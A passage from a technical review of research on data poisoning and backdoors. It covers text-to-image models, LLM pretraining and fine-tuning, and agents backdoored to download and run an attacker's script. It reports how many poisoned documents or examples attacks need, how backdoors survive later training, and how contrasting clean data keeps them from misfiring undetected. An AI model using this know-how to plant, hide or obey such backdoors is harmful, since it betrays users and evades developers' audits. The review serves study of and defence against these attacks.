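|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 18% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 31% | 92% |

The poisoned images are a tiny share of the whole dataset but a substantial share of the images for one concept. The attack's success rate is also much higher than the concept's poisoned share, whereas the two match closely on ImageNette. Shan and colleagues argue that clean images of a subject vary so much that they pull the model in different directions, while consistent poisoned images reinforce one another.

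Their optimised attack, Nightshade, uses poisoned images that look like normal pictures of the targeted concept, but the image encoder of a text-to-image model represents them much like typical pictures of something else. About 50 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The number needed therefore depends heavily on how strongly each poisoned image influences training.

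Shan and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data related to a concept. The number of Nightshade images needed for an ASR of 90% rose linearly with that amount, averaging 2% of the related clean images. So neither a fixed number nor a fixed share of the whole dataset was enough. The 2% figure probably doesn't apply to concepts with little clean data. For 2,260 related images it would mean about 45 poisoned ones, but 50 gave an ASR below 90% in the main experiments. Adding unrelated clean images instead would help show whether the poisoned share of the concept's images is what matters.

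Clean images from earlier training offered much less protection. Public models such as Stable Diffusion had already seen an average of 986,000 clean images related to each concept. When Shan and colleagues updated them with 100,000 new pairs, adding 750 mismatched pairs still gave an ASR of 85%. The poison was negligible compared with the pretraining data, but the update itself contained few clean images of each concept. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, for example, 100,000 new pairs contain only about 100 clean examples. A model poisoned with 500 Nightshade images still had an ASR of 84% after a later update with 200,000 clean images.

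Keeping the poisoned share of the whole dataset low also helps preserve clean performance. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts at once, with 100 poisoned images each, general image quality fell sharply. The FID of SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion, rose from 15.0 to 39.6. The same 25,000 images did less damage to the model trained from scratch on a million pairs, whose FID rose from 17.2 to 29.3.

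### Hidden and missing text triggers

Clean data should interfere less with a trigger that never occurs in normal captions. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) used an invisible character in the prompt to make Stable Diffusion add a patch to its images. Their main attack also changes the loss, but they compared it with data poisoning under the ordinary loss. As the poisoning rate rose, the MSE of the data-only attack fell, while its FID first improved and then worsened. The attack with the changed loss had a lower MSE and a better FID at every setting tested.

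Pan and colleagues found a smaller difference when they compared their own method with Zhai and colleagues' attack on 500 pictures of cats and dogs. They counted a generated image as a success if it had both the wrong animal and a patch. At a poisoning rate of 10%, their data-only method succeeded in 8.4% of images and Zhai and colleagues' attack, which changes the loss, in 11.6%. At 50%, the figures were 53.2% and 58.4%. Controlling the loss added only about three to five percentage points, though the methods also differed in their use of a text trigger.

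A trigger made of common words is hard to keep specific with plain poisoning. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion", the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. They had to change the training procedure to prevent this.

At the other extreme, *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) uses no text trigger. It hides a logo in training images so that a model trained on them adds the logo to pictures for many prompts. The main experiments on SDXL used poisoning rates of 25%, 50% and 100%. Higher rates made the attack more efficient but also easier to detect. A low rate was enough when the attacker added a phrase such as "4K, high quality" to the captions or put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. This fits the pattern of the other attacks, in which confining the poison to one phrase or subject reduces the amount of clean data that counteracts it.

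### The same poison in more clean data

In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the poisoning rate from the effect of the number of poisoned images. Their attack tries to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture that is not in its training data. Each poisoned image shows one element of the picture in a new scene, with a caption that describes the element correctly. The trigger is a prompt that combines these descriptions, which may lead the model to reassemble the original picture. The attack counts as a success if the generated image is similar enough to the original, as measured by a copy-detection program.

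The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with an average of 118 poisoned images and between 5,000 and 60,000 clean ones. In a second series of experiments, they held the number of clean images at 10,000 and reduced the number of poisoned ones. Each success rate is an average over 20 target pictures, with 100 images generated for each target.

| Poison count | Clean images | Poisoning rate | Success rate |
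|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

Using twelve times as much clean data with the same number of poisoned images reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 20. The poisoning rate predicts success much better than the number of poisoned images does. For example, 118 poisoned images among 30,000 clean ones gave a similar success rate to 36 among 10,000, despite being over three times as many. In five of the seven rows, the success rate is between 10 and 13 times the poisoning rate.

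This relationship does not carry over to other settings. In a separate experiment with 3,000 clean images from a different source, a poisoning rate of 5% gave a success rate of 17%, lower than the 25% in the table for a poisoning rate of 2.34%. Success rose to 48% at a poisoning rate of 10% and 55% at 15%. It also varied with the model. On a set of 842 Pokémon pictures with a poisoning rate of 10%, success rose from 9% for version 1.1 of Stable Diffusion to 33% for version 1.4, which had trained for longer. Wang, Shen and colleagues attribute this increase to newer versions being better at combining several elements in one picture.

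How to interpret the dilution depends on the length of training. If every model trained for the same number of epochs, each poisoned image appeared equally often in every run, so the additional clean images must have weakened its effect. If every model trained for the same number of steps, each poisoned image appeared less often in runs with larger datasets, which alone could reduce success, as the results for BadDiffusion suggest.

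Carlini and Terzis's attack on image-text models withstood this kind of dilution with 300 poisoned pairs but not with 75, which is closer to its threshold. In the fixed-count series, the attack on copyrighted pictures succeeded at most about a quarter of the time, so it was always far from saturation. Its trigger also consists of ordinary descriptions that can appear in clean captions. A stronger test of whether the number of poisoned samples can determine success in diffusion models would start with a saturated attack and a trigger that never appears in clean captions, then add clean data while keeping the number of exposures fixed. None of these studies ran such a test.

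## Language models poisoned during pretraining

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested, even though the training data grew more than twentyfold. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set at 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poison. In a study published after Souly and colleagues' work, 250 documents had no effect when the backdoor was more harmful.

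### Poison as a percentage

Zhang and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on the same 100 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.1% therefore meant 100 million poisoned tokens. They considered this rate realistic because earlier research had estimated that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a typical open training set.

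However, developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 0.1% of the training set is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) puts the training set of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% of which is 15 billion.

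Zhang and colleagues also looked for the lowest poisoning rate that works. They used a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and tried rates of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The attack worked at 0.001% and above, and 0.01% did about as well as 0.1%. Since every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the minimum could be either a share of the training data, between 0.0001% and 0.001%, or a fixed amount of poison, between 100,000 and a million tokens.

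### Measuring gibberish

Souly and colleagues used the same gibberish attack because they could measure it right after pretraining. Many other backdoors show up only after a developer has fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

The measure is perplexity. If a language model assigns probability pₜ to the t-th token of a text with T tokens, the text's perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log pₜ ).

Zhang and colleagues count a response as gibberish if its perplexity is above 100, which means a typical token has a probability below 1%.

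Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without. They subtracted the average perplexity of the normal continuations from that of the triggered ones, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The subtraction adjusts for small models writing less predictable text even without a trigger. Like an average MSE, the result can be the same whether all the continuations are rather strange or some are normal and others are complete nonsense.

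### The same 250 documents in more text

The study includes 72 models. In the main series, the researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions, and the researchers trained three models for each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents.

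The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The last two columns of the table come from descriptions of the study's charts published by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share, 250 documents | Perplexity starts to rise | Increase late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
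| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | after 75% of training | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | after 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | after 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | after 55% to 60% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model was the last to learn the backdoor and learned it least well, even though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times that of the largest model. If success depended on the poisoned share, the smallest model should have learned the backdoor first.

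With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose in all four model sizes between about 25% and 55% of the way through training and ended 355 to 460 higher. Doubling the number of poisoned documents therefore made the attack succeed earlier but hardly strengthened it in the larger models, which resembles how attack success in classifiers levels off as the poisoning rate rises.

The timing also explains why attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed. In the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, perplexity began to climb after training had used about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the data contained 250 or 500 of them. A run with only 100 ends just before that point.

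The largest model's training data contained 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, or about one per billion tokens, compared with one per 48 million for the smallest model. The much longer gaps in the largest model's data apparently did little to stop the documents' effects from accumulating. In Carlini and Terzis's image-text models, by contrast, 75 poisoned pairs became less effective when the clean data grew from one million pairs to three million.

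### Separating model size from the amount of data

One weakness of the main series is that the larger models also trained on more clean data. Larger models learn more from each example, so their size might have strengthened the attack by roughly as much as dilution weakened it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that each poisoned document may be more effective in a larger model.

To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of data, so the clean data varied by a factor of four at each size. In the smaller model, perplexity rose after 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of data, and in the larger one after 100 to 200. The number of poisoned documents needed therefore did not grow in proportion to the data. If it had, a model that needed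 100 documents with half the data would have needed 400 with double, and 250 would not have been enough.

The final strength of the attack is less certain. Anthropic describes one chart as showing a perplexity of 200 to 320 for the 2-billion-parameter model with the usual amount of data, but describes another as showing an increase of 410 to 520. The timing of the rise is therefore more reliable evidence than its size.

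Zhang and colleagues instead compared models of different sizes trained on the same data, and found no clear effect of size on the gibberish attack. A strong hidden effect of model size is therefore unlikely, but they tested poisoning rates a factor of ten apart, so they could have missed a modest one.

A fourfold range of dataset sizes is too narrow to rule out slow growth in the number of poisoned documents needed. If the number grew with the fourth root of dataset size, quadrupling the data would raise it by 41%, for example from 150 documents to 212, and both figures fall within the range observed for the smaller model. Going from 260 billion tokens to Llama 3's 15 trillion would raise it from 250 to about 690. Even at this rate of growth, the attack would need far fewer poisoned documents than if it required a fixed percentage of the data.

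### Why the rate still matters on a fixed dataset

On a dataset of fixed size, a higher poisoning rate means more poisoned documents, so the rate curves for classifiers remain valid even if only the number of poisoned documents matters. In that case, the steep part of the curve occurs at a lower rate in a larger dataset. An attack that needs 250 poisoned documents appears to have a threshold of 0.0035% in one of Souly and colleagues' training sets and 0.00016% in another.

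In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. They trained it for 300 steps, each with a batch of 1,024 text samples. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, and the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

Souly and colleagues found that the curves for different poisoning rates nearly coincided when they plotted the ASR against the number of poisoned samples used so far. At a rate of 5%, a model trains on about 307 poisoned samples in its first six steps. At 0.1%, it needs all 300 steps, and about 50 times as much text, to reach the same number. If clean data counteracted the poison, the model trained at 0.1% should have a much lower ASR at that point. These two extreme rates can be compared only up to about 307 samples, because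 the run with the lowest rate contains no more.

They also varied how much clean text the model was trained on before any poisoned text. They started from checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, used the same learning rate for each, and trained on batches in which every sample carried the backdoor. All three models had a high ASR after four of these batches. Earlier clean training gave them as little protection as it had given the public version of CLIP.

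### Many poisoned samples in one batch

In the Pythia runs, attack success depended on the share of poison in each poisoned batch as well as the total number of poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues compared shares of 10%, 25% and 50%, and placed a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. At larger shares, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to reach the same ASR. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to that total.

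Their proposed explanation is that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is an update of the weights, computed from the average error over a batch. If half of a batch is poisoned, its 512 poisoned samples contribute to one update, whereas at a share of 10%, about the same number of poisoned samples is spread over five updates, each of which can build on the last.

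The results support a moderate version of this hypothesis. Models trained on batches containing more poison learned the backdoor in slightly fewer training steps, so the extra poison does help, but the gain is small relative to the amount added. The researchers left a separate test of the hypothesis for future work.

The distinction between poisoned documents and poisoned updates hardly matters in a realistic attack. If 250 documents fell at random among the 143,000 batches of Pythia's full pretraining, probably no two would share a batch, so the two numbers would be equal. For the same reason, Souly and colleagues' main experiments cannot show which number determines success. If it is the number of poisoned updates, that would also explain why repeated exposure mattered for BadDiffusion, where training for more epochs had much the same effect as a higher poisoning rate.

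### When dilution does weaken learning

Other pretraining experiments show that the same number of examples can have different effects. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating some of them up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters memorised the inserted text less well when it was part of the larger set, so its share of the data mattered.

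*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) reports an even sharper dependence on how much of the training data the material makes up. When invented biographies made up 20% of the data and web text the rest, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after about 3,000 repetitions of each. At the same share, a model with 410 million parameters failed to memorise them after about 200 repetitions. In shorter runs, accuracy began to climb only once the share passed roughly 30%.

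Their explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and lowers its overall error most by using it to learn patterns in the web text. The biographies become worth storing only when they make up enough of the data. Backdoors could behave differently because they need less capacity. The smaller model's dataset held 320,000 biographies with five facts each, while the gibberish backdoor is a single rule that takes up almost no capacity. Its trigger also never occurs in clean text, so the clean data contains no counterexamples to the rule.

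The poisoning rate also affects how much clean performance suffers. Halder and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and training length, using higher poisoning rates than attackers normally would. They fitted a power law to the rise in perplexity, but its exponent changed with model size and training time, so no single formula converts poisoning rate into damage. Clean performance barely changed at the low rates in Souly and colleagues' experiments. One poisoned Pythia model stayed within about one percentage point of the original on seven standard tests.

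### Fading under further training

Backdoors weaken when training continues on clean data alone. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until its ASR was close to 100%, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR declined slowly, and the speed depended on how the poison had been distributed. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, the researchers draw no conclusion about which distribution lasts longest.

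Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These mistaken switches soon became rare during clean training, while the real trigger kept working for longer.

After pretraining, developers train a model further, in a stage called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example requests and answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to favour the better of two answers. Zhang and colleagues applied both to models whose pretraining data contained 0.1% poison. Three of their four attacks survived. These made the model produce gibberish, repeat a user's confidential prompt, or favour a chosen product or false claim. The gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the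 model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety.

Souly and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which reduced the ASR almost to zero. These examples directly oppose the planted behaviour of answering in German, whereas ordinary post-training contains little that opposes producing gibberish after a rare string. The failure of the harmful-request attack fits the same explanation, because safety training targets compliance with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues' models may also have been too weak to learn that behaviour, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. The 250-document result concerns models straight after pretraining, so it doesn't establish that a backdoor planted with that many documents would survive in a finished product.

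### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attacked a more dangerous kind of system, an agent that carries out requests by issuing computer commands. The backdoor is meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) on computer tasks with checkable answers.

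One trigger was a rare string hidden in the material the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The table gives the average ASR over three models.

| Parameters | Trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
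|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| 0.6 billion | File path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The backdoor became visible during SFT because the pretrained models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. DPO and RL then had little effect on the backdoor. Allowing 32 attempts per prompt raises the ASR considerably. In single attempts, the largest model's final ASR was 50.9% with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. The final ASR also varied widely between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the middle-sized model with the file path.

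Model size mattered much more than in the gibberish experiments. All three models had the same amount of data and poison, yet the final ASR for the file path rose with model size from 13% to 93%. For harder behaviours, larger models may therefore offset some of the effect of dilution, although Souly and colleagues' half and double runs made this unlikely for gibberish.

ASR also depended on how the poisoned documents presented the backdoor. The results in the table come from documents that describe it in ordinary prose. When the documents instead contained example conversations, at the same poisoning rate, the largest model's final ASR with the file path was only 3.2%.

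Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison, training one model per setting. With 250 poisoned documents, the ASR was zero in all five combinations of model size and trigger that they tested. The table shows the results for larger amounts with the rare string as the trigger.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison count | Poisoning rate | ASR after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
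| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Attack success didn't rise consistently with either the number of poisoned documents or the poisoning rate. The same 50,000 documents gave an ASR of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, with the highest at the middle rate. The attack on the model with 1.7 billion parameters even succeeded more often with 50,000 documents than in the main experiment, where three models of that size averaged 4.0% with about ten times as many. Because the sweep had a single run per setting and results varied so much between runs, it can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents determines success.

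Hu and colleagues' results show that 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, which explains part of the difference. Matching the token count of 250 gibberish documents would take about 2,100 of the shorter ones. But even 2,500 produced an attack success rate of at most 1.4%, so the agent's behaviour was harder to plant whether the poison is measured in documents or tokens. *SilentCall* found a similarly high threshold for an agent backdoor planted during fine-tuning, which never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

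The number of poisoned documents an attack uses matters greatly when the attacker has to place them on the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take comments on about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated posting. The 500,000 documents behind Hu and colleagues' strongest results would take comments on about 385 million pages.

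## Language models poisoned during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately and repeat each run. When Souly and colleagues raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, attack success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In one task, 50 to 90 of them gave an ASR above 80% at every dataset size. In other studies, the number needed ranges from about ten to 750 or more. The amount of clean data also matters in a separate way, because a model trained on too little of it shows the planted behaviour even when the trigger is absent.

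### A hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. The training data combined ordinary requests, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. They trained five models per setting, each for one epoch. When the examples were in random order, a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed.

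The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of that service.

They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer English questions in German after the trigger. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the largest set, that is one poisoned example in every 1,100 to 2,000. Each weight update used a single example, so there were typically more than a thousand clean updates between two poisoned ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, by contrast, a backdoor weakened once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The amount of clean data could still have a small effect within the range of 50 to 90, because most settings had only two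 or three runs, and many of those with 100,000 examples had only one.

Much of the added clean data probably did not counteract the backdoor. Souly and colleagues generated only 2,000 harmful questions for the Llama experiments, so most of the 100,000 examples must have been ordinary requests, which do not train the model to refuse a harmful request that contains the trigger.

Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on clean inputs, but poisoning did not noticeably reduce it further. On 100 school science questions, the original Llama model scored 95%. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, scored 75%, and one fine-tuned without poison scored 50%. The researchers attribute part of the loss to the training data, which contained no multiple-choice questions.

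### A formula for the effect of clean data

Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe their results. For Llama it found

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β is the poison count. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Poison count | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
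| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Clean data weakens the attack where its success rate is climbing steeply, but makes almost no difference near the ceiling of 86%. Carlini and Terzis's image-text models followed a similar pattern.

The formula also gives the number of extra poisoned examples needed to offset more clean data. To keep the ASR constant, 0.86^β has to shrink by the same factor that ln n grows. From 1,000 to 100,000 examples, ln n grows by a factor of 5/3, so β has to rise by ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. For an ASR of 50%, the number of poisoned examples rises from about 17 to about 20.

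Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas could fit the same range of data. Small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations the program may use, could produce a different formula. They describe the results as scaling trends rather than laws. The formula is a poor basis for predicting results on datasets of a billion examples.

Their formula for the German task is less reliable still:

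ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

The printed formula reaches 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and about 37 for n = 100,000. Both figures are well below the 50 to 90 that the researchers report for the same experiments. Either the formula or the description must be wrong, so the reported range is safer to use. In both formulas, the amount of clean data has little effect.

### Learning rate and the position of the poison

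The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the German task with 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples for an ASR above 80% at the highest learning rate and about 90 at one-sixteenth of that rate. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a range of learning rates on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The backdoor did not form reliably at low rates, while at high rates the model's general usefulness collapsed, sometimes along with the attack success rate. No single rate worked best for every combination of trigger and behaviour.

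Attack success also depends on when the poisoned examples appear in training. Souly and colleagues' attack on Llama worked best when they were spread evenly throughout. Placing 100 or more at the end was similarly effective if the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the learning rate declined towards zero. Placing them at the beginning mostly failed. Later clean training weakened the backdoor, and the ASR was close to zero after about 100,000 clean examples.

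Twenty poisoned examples could implant a backdoor when placed at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights so that the backdoor becomes harder to learn. In support of this, poisoning at the end of a run took fewer poisoned examples when the run had 1,000 examples than when it had 10,000. They have no good explanation for the effect, and earlier clean training made no such difference in their pretraining experiments.

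Clean examples that directly oppose the backdoor remove it much faster, as they did with Pythia. Souly and colleagues poisoned two GPT-3.5-turbo models, one with 90 examples and the other with 180. About 100 German questions with English answers were then enough to bring the ASR below 30% in both.

### Thresholds in other studies

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor attack with no harmful answers in the training data. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing a one-word trigger with the single word "Sure". An equal number of harmful requests without the trigger were paired with refusals, and the remaining examples were harmless.

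With 20 to 50 poisoned examples, the share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100%. The models then continued with harmful content in 60% to 80% of cases. The number of poisoned examples needed did not change much with model size or dataset size. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to reply "Sure" after about 50 poisoned examples, but it stopped after that word. The attack on it therefore succeeded if success means replying "Sure", but its attack success rate for harmful content was close to zero.

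When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to reliably reply "Sure". The smaller Llama model then produced harmful content for only about 20% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% of requests without it. The task was harder because the models had to apply a rule learned on harmless requests to harmful ones.

Some attacks need even less poison. *PoisonForge* (Sun, 2026) tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attack makes a model mention a chosen entity, such as a country, in its answers to one type of task. With ten poisoned examples among 1,000, the ASR exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models. That figure is for each model's most vulnerable configuration, so a typical attack would do worse. The ASR fell steadily as the required answers grew longer, and the poison's design mattered more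 than the model's size.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that a clean-label attack needed at least 100 poisoned examples to make a model misjudge the sentiment of texts containing a chosen phrase. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. A model with 770 million parameters reached only 24.8%, so larger models were easier to poison in this case.

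Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a simple backdoor into Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that makes it reply to a fixed sentence with a fixed phrase. The attack success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896.

### The 161 runs of *SilentCall*

*SilentCall* reports a similar threshold for a backdoor in an agent, based on runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the required attack success rate of 90%, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. The table groups the runs by the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number.

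| Poisoned share | Runs | Runs with an ASR of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 |

The study concludes that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determines success, partly because fewer runs succeeded at shares of 35–45% than at 25–35%. This drop is weak evidence because one of the two groups has only 17 runs and success generally rises with the share. The minimum of 750 poisoned examples is better evidence because it held even where 750 examples made up 49% of the data, while 22 runs succeeded with shares of 25–35%.

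Two features of the design limit the conclusion. Every run had at least 795 benign examples, so the sweep never tested a set in which fewer than 750 poisoned examples were the majority. All runs also lasted two epochs, so runs with more benign data had more updates in which to learn the backdoor.

The random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples, often decided whether the attack succeeded. With 2,000 poisoned examples, far above the minimum, and 2,386 benign ones, four runs that differed only in the seed had ASRs of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which models had learned the backdoor. The study used at most four seeds per setting and does not give a probability of success for any particular setting.

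### How clean data keeps a backdoor conditional

In *SilentCall*, the benign data strongly affected whether a backdoored model behaved normally without the trigger. The table covers the 63 runs that reached an ASR of 90%. Its last two columns concern requests without the trigger.

| Benign examples | Successful runs | Runs that misfired on at most 2% of requests | Median misfire rate |
|---|---|---|---|
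| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Of the 36 models fine-tuned on at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on at most 2% of requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 models fine-tuned on more poisoned examples than benign ones.

Simple arithmetic could explain why the threshold is one half. A model that learns the planted behaviour but ignores the trigger will give that behaviour a probability roughly equal to the poisoned share of the data. The researchers tested the models by always choosing the most probable next token, so such a model would misbehave on nearly every request once the share exceeded one half. Its ASR would be close to 100%, even though it had not learned to link the behaviour to the trigger. Many of the successes in the table's first two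 rows may be of this type, which is a reason to report misfires alongside the ASR.

The number of benign examples separates the runs that rarely misfired from the rest even better than the balance between benign and poisoned examples does. Of the 35 successful runs with at least 1,988 benign examples, 34 misfired on at most 2% of requests, compared with 4 of the 28 successful runs with fewer. The results therefore do not establish that the share of benign examples keeps a backdoor from firing without its trigger, since a minimum number of benign examples would explain them at least as well.

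Other experiments suggest that models learn the behaviour before they learn to restrict it to the trigger. In Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor, misfires peaked at 21% after about 1,024 training examples, just after the ASR had reached 100%, and fell to 1% by 16,000. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the rate of "Sure" replies without the trigger varied widely with few poisoned examples and dropped close to zero with 50 to 100. More clean data also reduced misfires. With the same amount of poison, GPT-3.5-turbo gave harmful answers to about 15% of untriggered requests after training on 1,000 examples and almost none after 2,500.

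Clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones are especially useful for preventing a backdoor from misfiring. Lamerton and Roger trained models with a backdoor that makes them encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one particular politician. The training data included similar conversations in which the user was not extreme or supported someone else, and the model refused. The 7-billion-parameter model misfired in 1.5% of test conversations without extreme intent and in none about other politicians. Without the contrasting examples, the rates were 22% and 19%, though the 19% is probably closer to 13% because the automated judge flagged some harmless replies.

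*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) found that beyond a certain poisoning rate, which differed between models, the attack success rate stopped rising and sometimes fell, while misfires kept increasing. The study used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Why the thresholds range from tens to hundreds

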